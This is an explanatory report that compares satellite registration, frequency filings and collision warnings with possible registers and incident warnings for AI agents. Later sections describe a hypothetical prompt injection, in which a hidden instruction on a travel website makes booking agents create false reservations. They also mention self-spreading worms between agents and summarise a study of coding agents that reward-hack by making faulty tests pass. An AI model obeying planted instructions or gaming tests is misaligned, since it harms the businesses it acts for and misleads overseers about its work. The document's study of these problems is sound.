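One official told UNOOSA that companies want "the prestige and publicity" of having their satellites registered. Others said a record of successful launches and compliance helps companies win business. This is plausible for a company's first satellite, though probably less so for the thousandth in a constellation. The evidence also comes from officials rather than the companies.

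Reminders seem to help too. During its 2023 study, UNOOSA received registrations for old satellites and new or updated contact details for about 50 national registration officials. This fits McDowell's finding that the most common reason for a missing entry was an oversight.

### Liability, paperwork and secrecy

Registering a satellite adds no liability, but a registry entry makes a launching State's involvement easier to prove. A government that expects another launching State to register the satellite may therefore prefer to wait. Liability can also encourage registration, since it gives countries with launch sites a reason to settle who will register a foreign satellite before they allow its launch.

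Registering a satellite takes little paperwork by the standards of the space industry. Russia charges nothing for registration, and some countries with only a few satellites keep their registry in a spreadsheet. Most of the effort goes into getting the operator, the space agency and the foreign ministry to pass on the same information.

Secrecy affects what States write more than whether they register. Jakhu and colleagues found that States often supply information so general that it may not create the transparency the convention's drafters had hoped for. But a government that can describe a spy satellite vaguely has little reason to leave it unregistered. If the convention required more detail, the entries would be more useful, but there would probably be fewer of them.

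### Registration as a condition of market access

Masson-Zwaan and colleagues recommend that governments put pressure on one another through trade. A country could allow a foreign satellite company to sell services there only if a launching State had registered the company's satellites. Any country could do this without amending the convention, though a large market would have far more influence than a small one.

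The condition would have helped with NSS-6 and NSS-7, which neither France nor the Netherlands would register. If several of New Skies' main markets had required an entry, the company would have had a commercial reason to press the two governments to settle the matter. The condition would not affect military or university satellites that have no foreign customers.

A rule that keeps out unregistered satellites could punish companies for their governments' delays, because only a government can register a satellite with the UN. A fairer rule would accept proof that the company had supplied its data and that a government had promised in writing to register the satellite. Otherwise a country could use a backlog at the UN as an excuse to keep out its own companies' competitors.

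### The worry about lenient States

Shipowners often register their vessels in countries with light rules, and satellite operators might do the same. Some governments told UNOOSA that they avoid strict licence conditions for fear of putting their own industry at a disadvantage. Others complained of unfair competition because some countries give operators 25 years to remove a dead satellite from orbit, while others give them only five.

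These comments show that governments feel the competition, but they don't show that operators have moved because of it. Registration costs so little that few companies would move to avoid it. Rules on debris and insurance are a more likely reason to move.

An operator can't register a satellite in just any country, because the State of registry has to be a launching State. The operator could set up a subsidiary in a lenient country and have the subsidiary buy the launch, which would probably make that country a launching State. But the country would then be liable for damage the satellite caused, so it has some reason to be careful about which operators it attracts.

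### A register that offers protection

Satellite operators have a strong reason to have their frequencies recorded in the International Telecommunication Union's Master International Frequency Register. Allison explains that a properly recorded satellite gains "international recognition", which means that other governments must take its frequencies into account when they assign their own. A station that breaks the rules and interferes with the satellite must stop immediately.

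Once an operator's government has filed the plans, the Radiocommunication Bureau of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) checks them and publishes them in a fortnightly circular. Other governments look for conflicts with their own systems and negotiate with the filing government if they find any. Within seven years of the first filing, the filing government must finish these negotiations, pay the ITU's fees, supply evidence that the project is real, and bring the frequencies into use.

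Some governments won't license a satellite without proof that it has frequencies, so the two registers can support each other. A regulator that handles both registers can collect the data for the UN Register from an operator that is applying mainly to get frequencies.

### Paper satellites

Most frequencies and orbits go to whoever files first, so applicants have reason to file early and ask for more than they need. This leads to "paper satellites", filings for systems that may never fly. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, and it later leased some of those it kept to foreign companies. The planned constellation of more than 300,000 satellites mentioned earlier would have about 15 times as many satellites as are now in orbit.

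Empty filings impose costs on everyone who files later, because they have to negotiate with the owners of systems that may not exist. Higher fees alone are a poor remedy. Suppose a filing costs €50,000 and has a 5% chance of leading to a deal worth €10 million. The expected profit is

0.05 × €10,000,000 − €50,000 = €450,000

The fee would have to rise to €500,000 to remove that profit, and many honest newcomers couldn't afford that. A deposit returned at launch would cost speculators more, on average, than serious operators. If a speculator has a 95% chance of losing the deposit, setting it at about €474,000 removes the expected profit. A serious operator with a 90% chance of launching would have to put up the same sum, but its expected loss would be only about €47,000.

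The ITU relies mainly on deadlines. A geostationary satellite has to be operating within seven years of filing, but that was too short for a constellation of thousands. At a conference in 2019, governments decided that a constellation in lower orbits needs only one working satellite by that deadline. Large communications constellations must then reach 10% of their planned size within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and 100% within fourteen. If a constellation misses a target, the Bureau reduces its entry.

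Entries can also lapse after launch. A government must tell the Bureau if it suspends use of a frequency for six months or more, and it has three years to resume use. If reliable information suggests that a frequency is not in use, the Bureau asks the government and may cancel the entry if it gets no answer. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board reviews cancellations, and a government can appeal to the next conference. Glaude and colleagues write that a filing must also be updated or removed when a satellite's mission ends, unless a replacement takes over immediately.

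The deadlines take constant work to enforce. In June 2025 the ITU sent governments a notice about networks whose seven-year deadlines fell in the first half of 2026 (ITU, 2025). The trade publication Space Intel Report covered rulings in November 2026 on whether events beyond the operators' control justified more time for Korean, Thai and Omani satellites. Operators can also try to meet a deadline with token hardware. Space Intel Report says Oman has struggled to get a "placeholder satellite" to 73.5 degrees east, and that the ITU has rebuffed Oman again.

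The UN Register, which offers operators little, therefore tends to miss real satellites, while the ITU tends to receive filings for satellites that don't exist. Offering a benefit does get owners to register, but someone then has to remove the empty entries.

A register of agents would have the same problem if registration brought privileges. If websites let each registered agent make 100 requests an hour, someone who registered 1,000 agents could make 100,000, perhaps with a single program behind them all. The limit should therefore apply to the responsible person or company, and unused entries should expire within weeks. One trivial request shouldn't count as use, or owners would use such requests to keep empty entries, as satellite operators have used placeholder satellites.

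### Gatekeepers for agents

A gatekeeper provides a service that an agent needs and can require identification first, as a launch company can for a satellite. Agents have several possible gatekeepers, but as of late 2026 most of these gatekeepers identify a customer or a publisher instead of the agent.

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | What it usually asks for | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
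| Model provider | Use of the model | A customer account and payment details | Use an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | Computing power | A customer account and payment details | Run on a private machine |
| App store or tool directory | A listing | The publisher's account or identity | Get the software to users directly |
| Payment network | A payment | Registration of the agent, but only in special schemes | Use an ordinary checkout page |
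| Website | Access | Usually nothing, though some check signatures | Pass as a human visitor |
| Government portal | An official service | The user's login | Use its owner's login |

Payment networks have gone furthest in giving owners a reason to register their agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, is open only to agents that Mastercard has registered and verified. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from the same year, lets a shop use an agent's signature to check that Visa has approved it. Neither scheme stops an agent from typing its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page.

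OpenAI asks some developers for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to certain models. This helps trace a customer, but the customer can still run many agents under one account. Estonia's bill would give government portals a way to distinguish an agent from its owner.

None of these gatekeepers appears to require that an agent be listed in a public register, and each is easier to avoid than the rocket a satellite needs to reach orbit. An agent on a private machine can do without the first three in the table, though it still needs a bank to move money and a phone company to call strangers.

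### Why agents might carry identifiers voluntarily

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues argue that identifiers could spread because the people and businesses that deal with agents want them. A bank or shop bears some of the risk when an unknown agent malfunctions or commits fraud, so it could offer unidentified agents slower or more limited service. Users would then prefer agents with identifiers, and developers would have to supply them to keep their customers.

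One precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. No central authority forced websites to adopt it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it, and it gradually became the norm. An AI assistant could similarly warn its user before dealing with an agent that had no identifier.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the legal identity of the person or company behind an agent. Customers of an online marketplace may be more willing to hire an agent if they know that someone is accountable for its work. Platforms also have a reason to check identities, since one person can open many fake accounts. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it.

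The strength of this demand depends on what a business could lose. Suppose a shop earns €8 on each honest order from an unidentified agent and loses €200 on each fraudulent one. Refusing such orders saves money only if more than about 4% are fraudulent. A bank that earns €1 on a transfer and could lose €5,000 should refuse such transfers if more than about one in 5,000 is fraudulent. Banks are therefore likely to demand identifiers long before most shops do, and a shop that demanded them first might lose sales to competitors.

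Many websites also serve ordinary programs that have no identifiers, so requiring one from every automated visitor would shut out useful software. The 2025 paper suggests a separate entrance for agents, with a simpler interface and higher limits, where a site could require an identifier. It warns that agents will have less reason to use this entrance as they get better at using pages designed for people. That has probably happened to a large extent already, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' tests could shop and book flights on ordinary web pages.

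### Concentration of power

A few companies made most browsers, so they could push websites towards HTTPS. Identifiers for agents would spread fastest if a few companies were similarly dominant, but this would give those companies power over everyone else's agents. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could refuse to recognise its competitors' identifiers, or build a reputation system that doesn't let users take their reputations elsewhere. They compare the second case to a restaurant that can't transfer its Yelp profile to Google.

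A poor system could also be hard to replace. Internet providers tell one another how to route traffic through the Border Gateway Protocol, which originally had no way to verify that information. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Providers have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version, because leaving a common system puts a provider at a disadvantage until enough others leave too.

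A launch company may ask which State will register a satellite, but it doesn't keep the register or choose the State. Payment networks and websites could likewise be required to accept an identifier from any issuer that met a public standard. They would still decide whom to serve, but an agent's developer wouldn't need a competitor's approval to get an identifier.

### Small developers and those who won't comply

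A large company can assign staff to registration, but a volunteer who publishes an open-source agent may never know who runs it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people who run their own agents could be denied access to services or forced to use a commercial deployer. They suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues HTTPS certificates automatically. The person running the agent could request an identifier through the software, so the volunteer wouldn't have to register every copy.

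However, easy registration limits how much can be checked about an applicant. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web domain but not that the applicant is honest, so fraudulent websites can get certificates too. An equally quick identifier for agents would show that the same key was in use from one day to the next, but little about who held it. Thorough checks would reveal more about the holder but exclude more hobbyists.

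The people whose compliance matters most may not comply, or may comply only on paper. A user could lend an identifier to someone else or buy goods for them, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Worse, a trusted label may attract the people who most need to look trustworthy. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. A 2009 analysis by Edelman, cited in the 2025 paper, found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A misleading label does more harm than a paper satellite, which wastes other operators' time but doesn't persuade anyone to trust it.

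### Limiting the duty to high-stakes actions

Chan and colleagues address the concern about burdens by proposing that governments and businesses require identifiers only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions or when contacting people by telephone, online message or crowdwork platform. Elsewhere, services could limit how fast an unidentified agent works instead of excluding it.

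This would spare most small developers from registering. Someone whose agent sorts photographs at home would have nothing to register, while a travel company would need an identifier for a booking assistant that spends customers' money. The bank or telephone company could ask for the identifier when the agent tries to make a payment or call, so nobody would have to predict everything an agent might do.

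If identifiers were compulsory only for payments above €1,000, an agent could avoid this by making ten payments of €900, so the limit should apply to the total over a day or a week. The rule would also need to cover companies that resell telephone or messaging services, since the original supplier may see only the reseller, not the reseller's customers.

Limiting the duty in this way does less to prevent deliberate evasion. A scammer's agent can talk a victim into making the transfer, and the bank then sees a real customer using their own account. The telephone company has a better chance of stopping the scam, but only if it can tell that software is making the call. If it can't, it can still limit the number of calls from a new account and require proof of identity from anyone who wants to make thousands of them.

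## Sharing the data and warning others in time

A collision warning is useful only if it reaches an operator who can still move a satellite. Trackers, analysts and operators in different countries usually have a few days to relay the warning and act on it. A warning about an AI agent would have to pass through a similar chain of people, probably in much less time.

### One warning from start to finish

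A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, such as a working satellite and a dead one. *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023) describes the usual warning process. The US Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron predicts the paths of the objects it tracks, compares them, and sends a message about each conjunction to the owners or operators involved. They assess the risk themselves and decide whether to move a satellite.

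On Tuesday the working satellite's operator gets a message with the time of the conjunction, the predicted gap between the two satellites, and an estimate of how wrong that gap could be. The satellites will pass each other at several kilometres per second, so analysts can treat both paths as straight lines. Only the sideways gap then matters, and they measure it on a flat plane at right angles to the direction of approach. The standard formula for the probability of a collision is

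P = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) × ∬ exp[−½((x − d₁)²/σ₁² + (y − d₂)²/σ₂²)] dx dy

with the integral taken over the circle x² + y² ≤ R². R is the combined radius of the two satellites, which touch if their centres come that close. The predicted gaps in the plane's two directions are d₁ and d₂, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors in them. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

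If the satellites are small compared with the errors, the curve's height hardly changes across the circle. Analysts can then multiply its height at the centre by the circle's area, πR², which gives

P ≈ R²/(2σ₁σ₂) × exp[−½(d₁²/σ₁² + d₂²/σ₂²)]

Suppose R is 5 metres and the predicted gap is 300 metres sideways and 50 metres in height. New observations shrink the errors each day, but we assume for simplicity that the predicted gap stays the same.

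| Day | Sideways error (σ₁) | Height error (σ₂) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 2,000 m | 500 m | 1 in 81,000 |
| Wednesday | 200 m | 50 m | 1 in 4,100 |
| Thursday | 100 m | 25 m | 1 in 133,000 |

Operators generally move a satellite if the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Silverstein, so Wednesday's figure is high enough to justify a manoeuvre but Thursday's is not. Tuesday's figure is low only because the analysts know so little about where the dead satellite will be, so an operator would be wrong to treat it as good news.

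An operator whose satellite can move quickly may wait for Thursday's data, but one whose satellite needs several orbits to get out of the way may have to decide on Wednesday and risk making an unnecessary manoeuvre. The threshold is also only a convention. An operator who ignored 100 warnings of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of a collision, which might be acceptable for a cheap CubeSat but not for a space station with a crew.

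The manoeuvre can be tiny. If the satellite speeds up by ten centimetres per second half an orbit before the conjunction, it will pass about 350 metres higher, and the collision probability in this example falls almost to zero. But the new path could lead to another conjunction, so analysts have to screen it before the engine fires. EU SST's *Two recent examples of operational coordination in space* describes how the European tracking partnership helped EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, design a manoeuvre that would also avoid a fragment of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 249.

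### Who shares what

Governments and companies that want more than the public catalogue on Space-Track can sign data-sharing agreements with the US military, which had signed 100 by April 2019. Partners can get more precise orbital data and help planning launches and manoeuvres.

SpaceX has agreed to supply observations from Stargaze, its tracking system, in return for data from a more accurate military catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), which relays reporting by Breaking Defense. The agreement isn't public. An unnamed Space Force official said SpaceX could use the military data internally but not for commercial benefit. Competitors fear that the data will improve Stargaze at their expense.

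The United States is moving its public warning service from the military to the Commerce Department's new Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) reports 94 pilot organisations with over 15,635 satellites in December 2026, up from 17 organisations in February. Fourteen governments also have accounts. That satellite total is close to ESA's count of all working satellites, although the two counts may not cover the same ones.

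TraCSS has grown despite the Commerce Department's budget proposals. The department's 2026 request would have cancelled it. In April 2026 the department again proposed to halt work, this time while it devised a new structure, possibly with user fees (ISS Tracker, *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*). An official later told Congress that the 2027 request did continue the programme, FedScoop reports. In May a House committee approved $50 million for the office that runs TraCSS, against the $11 million requested (ISS Tracker, *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*). But in August the system was still in pilot mode because of budget uncertainty (Jewett 2026, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). Satellite operators may hesitate to depend on it until its funding is more secure.

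Europe's service, EU SST, has 19 member countries and uses about 70 national and commercial sensors. According to the European Commission's *EU SST celebrates 10 years of operations* (2026), it protects more than 690 satellites, and operators outside the EU can use it. It also offers a portal where operators can coordinate. The EU's space agency has invited bids to build a wider traffic coordination platform (EUSPA, *Space Traffic Coordination Platform (STCP)*).

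Different services may send an operator conflicting warnings. TraCSS and EU SST use different data and algorithms, so the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS-EU SST Joint Studies & Service Comparison* expects their results to differ at least somewhat. In April 2021 EU SST put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage at one in five, while other analysts put it at one in fifty (Silverstein). Neither object could maneuver, and they missed each other. The exponential in the formula is so sensitive to the errors that two estimates can differ tenfold without anyone having made a mistake. But Silverstein points out that many analysts use proprietary models, so an operator often can't find out why two estimates disagree.

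Operators also exchange information directly, above all ephemerides, which are tables of where a satellite will be at given times. An owner's ephemeris can include planned manoeuvres, which radar cannot predict. Operators submit GPS positions and manoeuvre plans to SpaceX's Stargaze system, and SpaceX compares them with its catalogue and the planned paths of its Starlink satellites, according to SmallSat News (2026). The system also looks for unannounced manoeuvres by satellites whose owners share nothing. SpaceX offers the service free to participating operators, but relying on it would make their safety depend partly on a competitor.

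### When the message doesn't get through

In late August 2019 ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to a Starlink satellite. SpaceX later said the two teams had emailed on 28 August, when the collision risk was about 1 in 50,000, and agreed that neither satellite needed to move. US estimates of the risk then rose to about 1 in 590. The tracking and analysis had worked, but SpaceX said a bug in its paging system had prevented the operator on call from seeing further messages about the increase. ESA raised Aeolus's orbit on 2 September, half an orbit before the close approach.

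Other disputes are about whether there was any danger. In a 2021 note to the UN Secretary-General, China said it had moved its space station twice, in July and October, to avoid Starlink satellites. The United States replied in its own note that none had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein suggests that China may have a lower threshold for moving, or that the two countries' instruments or calculations differ. The notes came far too late to help decide whether to move the station.

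In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a vice-president at Starlink, complained publicly that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite. As far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it checks its launch times against known objects and that the approach happened nearly 48 hours after its rocket released the satellites. Both accounts could be true, because a launch company's check may cover only the first hours and trackers may need days to identify new satellites. That would leave a period when no one can warn operators of a close approach.

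In the AMOS Conference's *2025 Key Findings International SSA STM Operator Exchange* (2026), satellite operators described contact with China as very labour-intensive and unsustainable as constellations grow. China still didn't share ephemerides or manoeuvre plans, though the operators hoped it would for its new large constellations. SpaceX now considers unshared ephemerides the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). SpaceX runs a service that collects ephemerides, so it has an interest in saying this, but the cases above give the claim some support.

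### What governments withhold

Amateurs can work out some of the orbits that governments keep secret. Orbital Focus' *Satellite & Spacecraft Launches and Detailed Orbits* (2026) uses their observations where no official orbit is available. Manoeuvre plans are harder to work out, because amateurs can see a satellite's new path only after it has moved.

Raw tracking measurements can be sensitive even when the orbit is public. *Advancing Concepts for Global SSA Coordination* (2025), a joint study by TraCSS and EU SST, distinguishes these measurements from finished products such as ephemerides and collision warnings. Raw measurements may show how precise a radar is and when it was tracking, while a warning reveals much less. In an earlier joint experiment, the Office of Space Commerce had to clear the release of raw measurements with two military organisations. An official told Breaking Defense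 that this was slow even for a few satellites, and that one concern was revealing too much about sensitive satellites.

A government can keep its spy satellite's orbit secret and still avoid collisions by privately comparing that orbit with the published orbits of other satellites and moving its own if necessary. This works as long as the other satellite keeps to its published path. If the other operator also moves its satellite without saying so, or if two governments each hide a satellite from the other, there may be nobody who has both of the orbits needed to predict a collision.

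### Privacy in a register of agents

Deployers and users of AI agents have reasons for secrecy too. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that identifiers could help attackers choose their targets. If logs of agents' activity leaked, a thief could see which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit most, then plant hidden instructions on one of those websites for the agents to read. A directory of agents' contact addresses would be equally useful to scammers.

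Users could also be at risk. Less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Someone might trace an agent's entry to a patient who uses the agent to research an illness, or to an employee who uses it to prepare a complaint.

One reply is tiered access, which gives different people different parts of an entry.

| Who is asking | What they could see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
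| Anyone | Whether the identifier is valid, and where to send a complaint | None |
| A shop or bank | The deployer and the limits on what the agent may do | The agent has contacted it |
| An investigator | The user behind a particular action, and the relevant logs | A court order or similar authority |

The tiers protect users only from people who follow the rules. A thief who breaks into the register, or a government that gives its own police routine access, would see everything. Keeping users' names in the deployers' records instead of the central register would limit what one break-in could expose. It would also slow investigations, since a court order for those records may take days and an agent can do its damage in minutes.

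Another response is to use a pseudonymous identifier, as in the licence-plate scheme described earlier. The identifier stays the same across uses, but only a trusted intermediary knows whose it is. Chan and colleagues compare the intermediary to an internet provider, which may identify a customer in a criminal investigation, but they leave open who should be able to ask for an identity and on what grounds.

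A pseudonym protects a user's privacy less if her agent uses it everywhere. Suppose Anna's agent gives the same pseudonym to a shoe shop, a pharmacy and a trade union. The shoe shop has her address, so if the three pooled their records, they could link all of them to her by name. Using a different pseudonym for each service would prevent this, but then two shops couldn't tell that the same agent had attacked them both. Only the intermediary could connect the attacks, and its records would become the most valuable ones to steal.

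Warnings require less disclosure than investigations, because an intermediary could forward a warning to the person responsible for an agent without telling the sender who that person is. A register could therefore support fast warnings even if it released identities slowly.

### What an agent warning would contain

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a travel website that makes visiting AI agents book rooms nobody wants. A hotel then notices 400 false reservations from one travel company's booking assistant. The hotel's warning could follow the general form of a satellite collision message.

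| Collision warning | Equivalent for the booking assistant |
|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers of both objects | Identifiers of the deployment, its version and the sessions involved |
| Time of closest approach | When the false bookings began, and whether they are continuing |
| Predicted gap and its likely error | What the hotel saw, and how sure it is of the cause |
| Probability of collision | Likely harm if nobody acts |
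| Organisation that sent it | The hotel's signature and a contact |

The row on probability would be the hardest to fill. Analysts can calculate the chance that two satellites will collide, but no formula predicts how many other agents will read the website and obey it. The hotel would do better to report the 400 bookings and the times than to invent a percentage.

A collision message goes to one or two known operators. The hotel's warning should go first to the travel company, which can pause the assistant, and to the developer, which may be able to fix the weakness for all its customers. The owner of the travel website also needs the warning to remove the instruction. Other hotels and other deployers of the same model could use a shorter version. If the travel company doesn't answer, the host can cut off the assistant's computing power. A register that listed a current contact for each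 deployment would save the hotel from searching for these people during the attack.

Chan and colleagues propose that agents themselves should file incident reports. Developers and deployers already monitor their own systems, but an agent's deployer can't see what happens after the agent passes a harmful instruction to another company's agent, while the receiving agent might. These reports could also reveal agents on private machines. The proposal has three parts: tools for collecting and filing reports, ways to filter out worthless ones, and methods for analysing and answering large numbers of reports.

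Filtering the reports may be the hardest part, because an attacker could send thousands of convincing false reports to distract a regulator or get a competitor's agent suspended. Linking each report to a verified person or company would discourage this, but also some honest reports. Companies may keep quiet about their own failures for fear of bad publicity. Chan and colleagues point to aviation, where confidential reporting reduces that fear. If an agent carried no identifier, its victim might have little to report except that something had happened.

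In 2025, the existing reporting schemes took reports only from people, and those run by civil society groups didn't oblige any company or government to respond. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law covers severe model failures, not false hotel bookings, and its 15-day deadline is better suited to later study than to warning a hotel that needs an answer the same day.

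Agents could also broadcast warnings directly to one another, for example about a newly discovered security flaw. Chan and colleagues note that the same channel could carry spam or worms (malicious messages that make each infected agent pass them on). The channel's operator would need to be able to block a sender and withdraw messages already sent.

### Does a timely warning change what agents do?

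*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between agents and whether warnings stop it. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

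When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared their earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Warnings from an honest agent in the team's chat greatly reduced cheating when the cheat was unlabelled. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat was unlabelled. Vaid concludes that warnings should arrive before the system accepts the work. This is plausible, but that experiment varied the label, not the timing of the warning.

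Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record barely reduced cheating, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Copying may not explain all of the rise, because in a separate experiment agents cheated more after merely seeing honest teammates fail.

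These results come from one kind of programming task, and most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The warnings were also true, and the agents didn't have to pick them out from hundreds of false ones. The study is good evidence that a prompt warning can change what some agents do, but it can't show how well a public warning service would work.

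### Comparison with debris cascades

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that collisions in orbit would produce fragments that would cause further collisions. If the number of objects in a region doubles, the number of pairs that could collide roughly quadruples. Such a cascade can be slow. In 2021 a piece of debris from a Russian launch hit the Chinese satellite YunHai 1-02 and broke it up, which Silverstein describes as only the fifth confirmed collision between catalogued objects.

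In Vaid's networks, as in a debris cascade, one event makes the next more likely. But the agents could read a warning and change course, whereas a warning of a collision with a fragment helps only if the other object is a satellite that can move. Fragments may also stay in orbit for decades, while the cheating in Vaid's networks stopped at the second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. That recovery may not be typical, since in a smaller experiment 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

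Warnings about agents can spread the problem they describe, unlike collision warnings, which don't create more debris. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. A warning that included the working method could spread it in the same way. The hotel's public notice should therefore name the website to avoid and leave out the hidden instruction, which only the developer and the people fixing the fault need to see.
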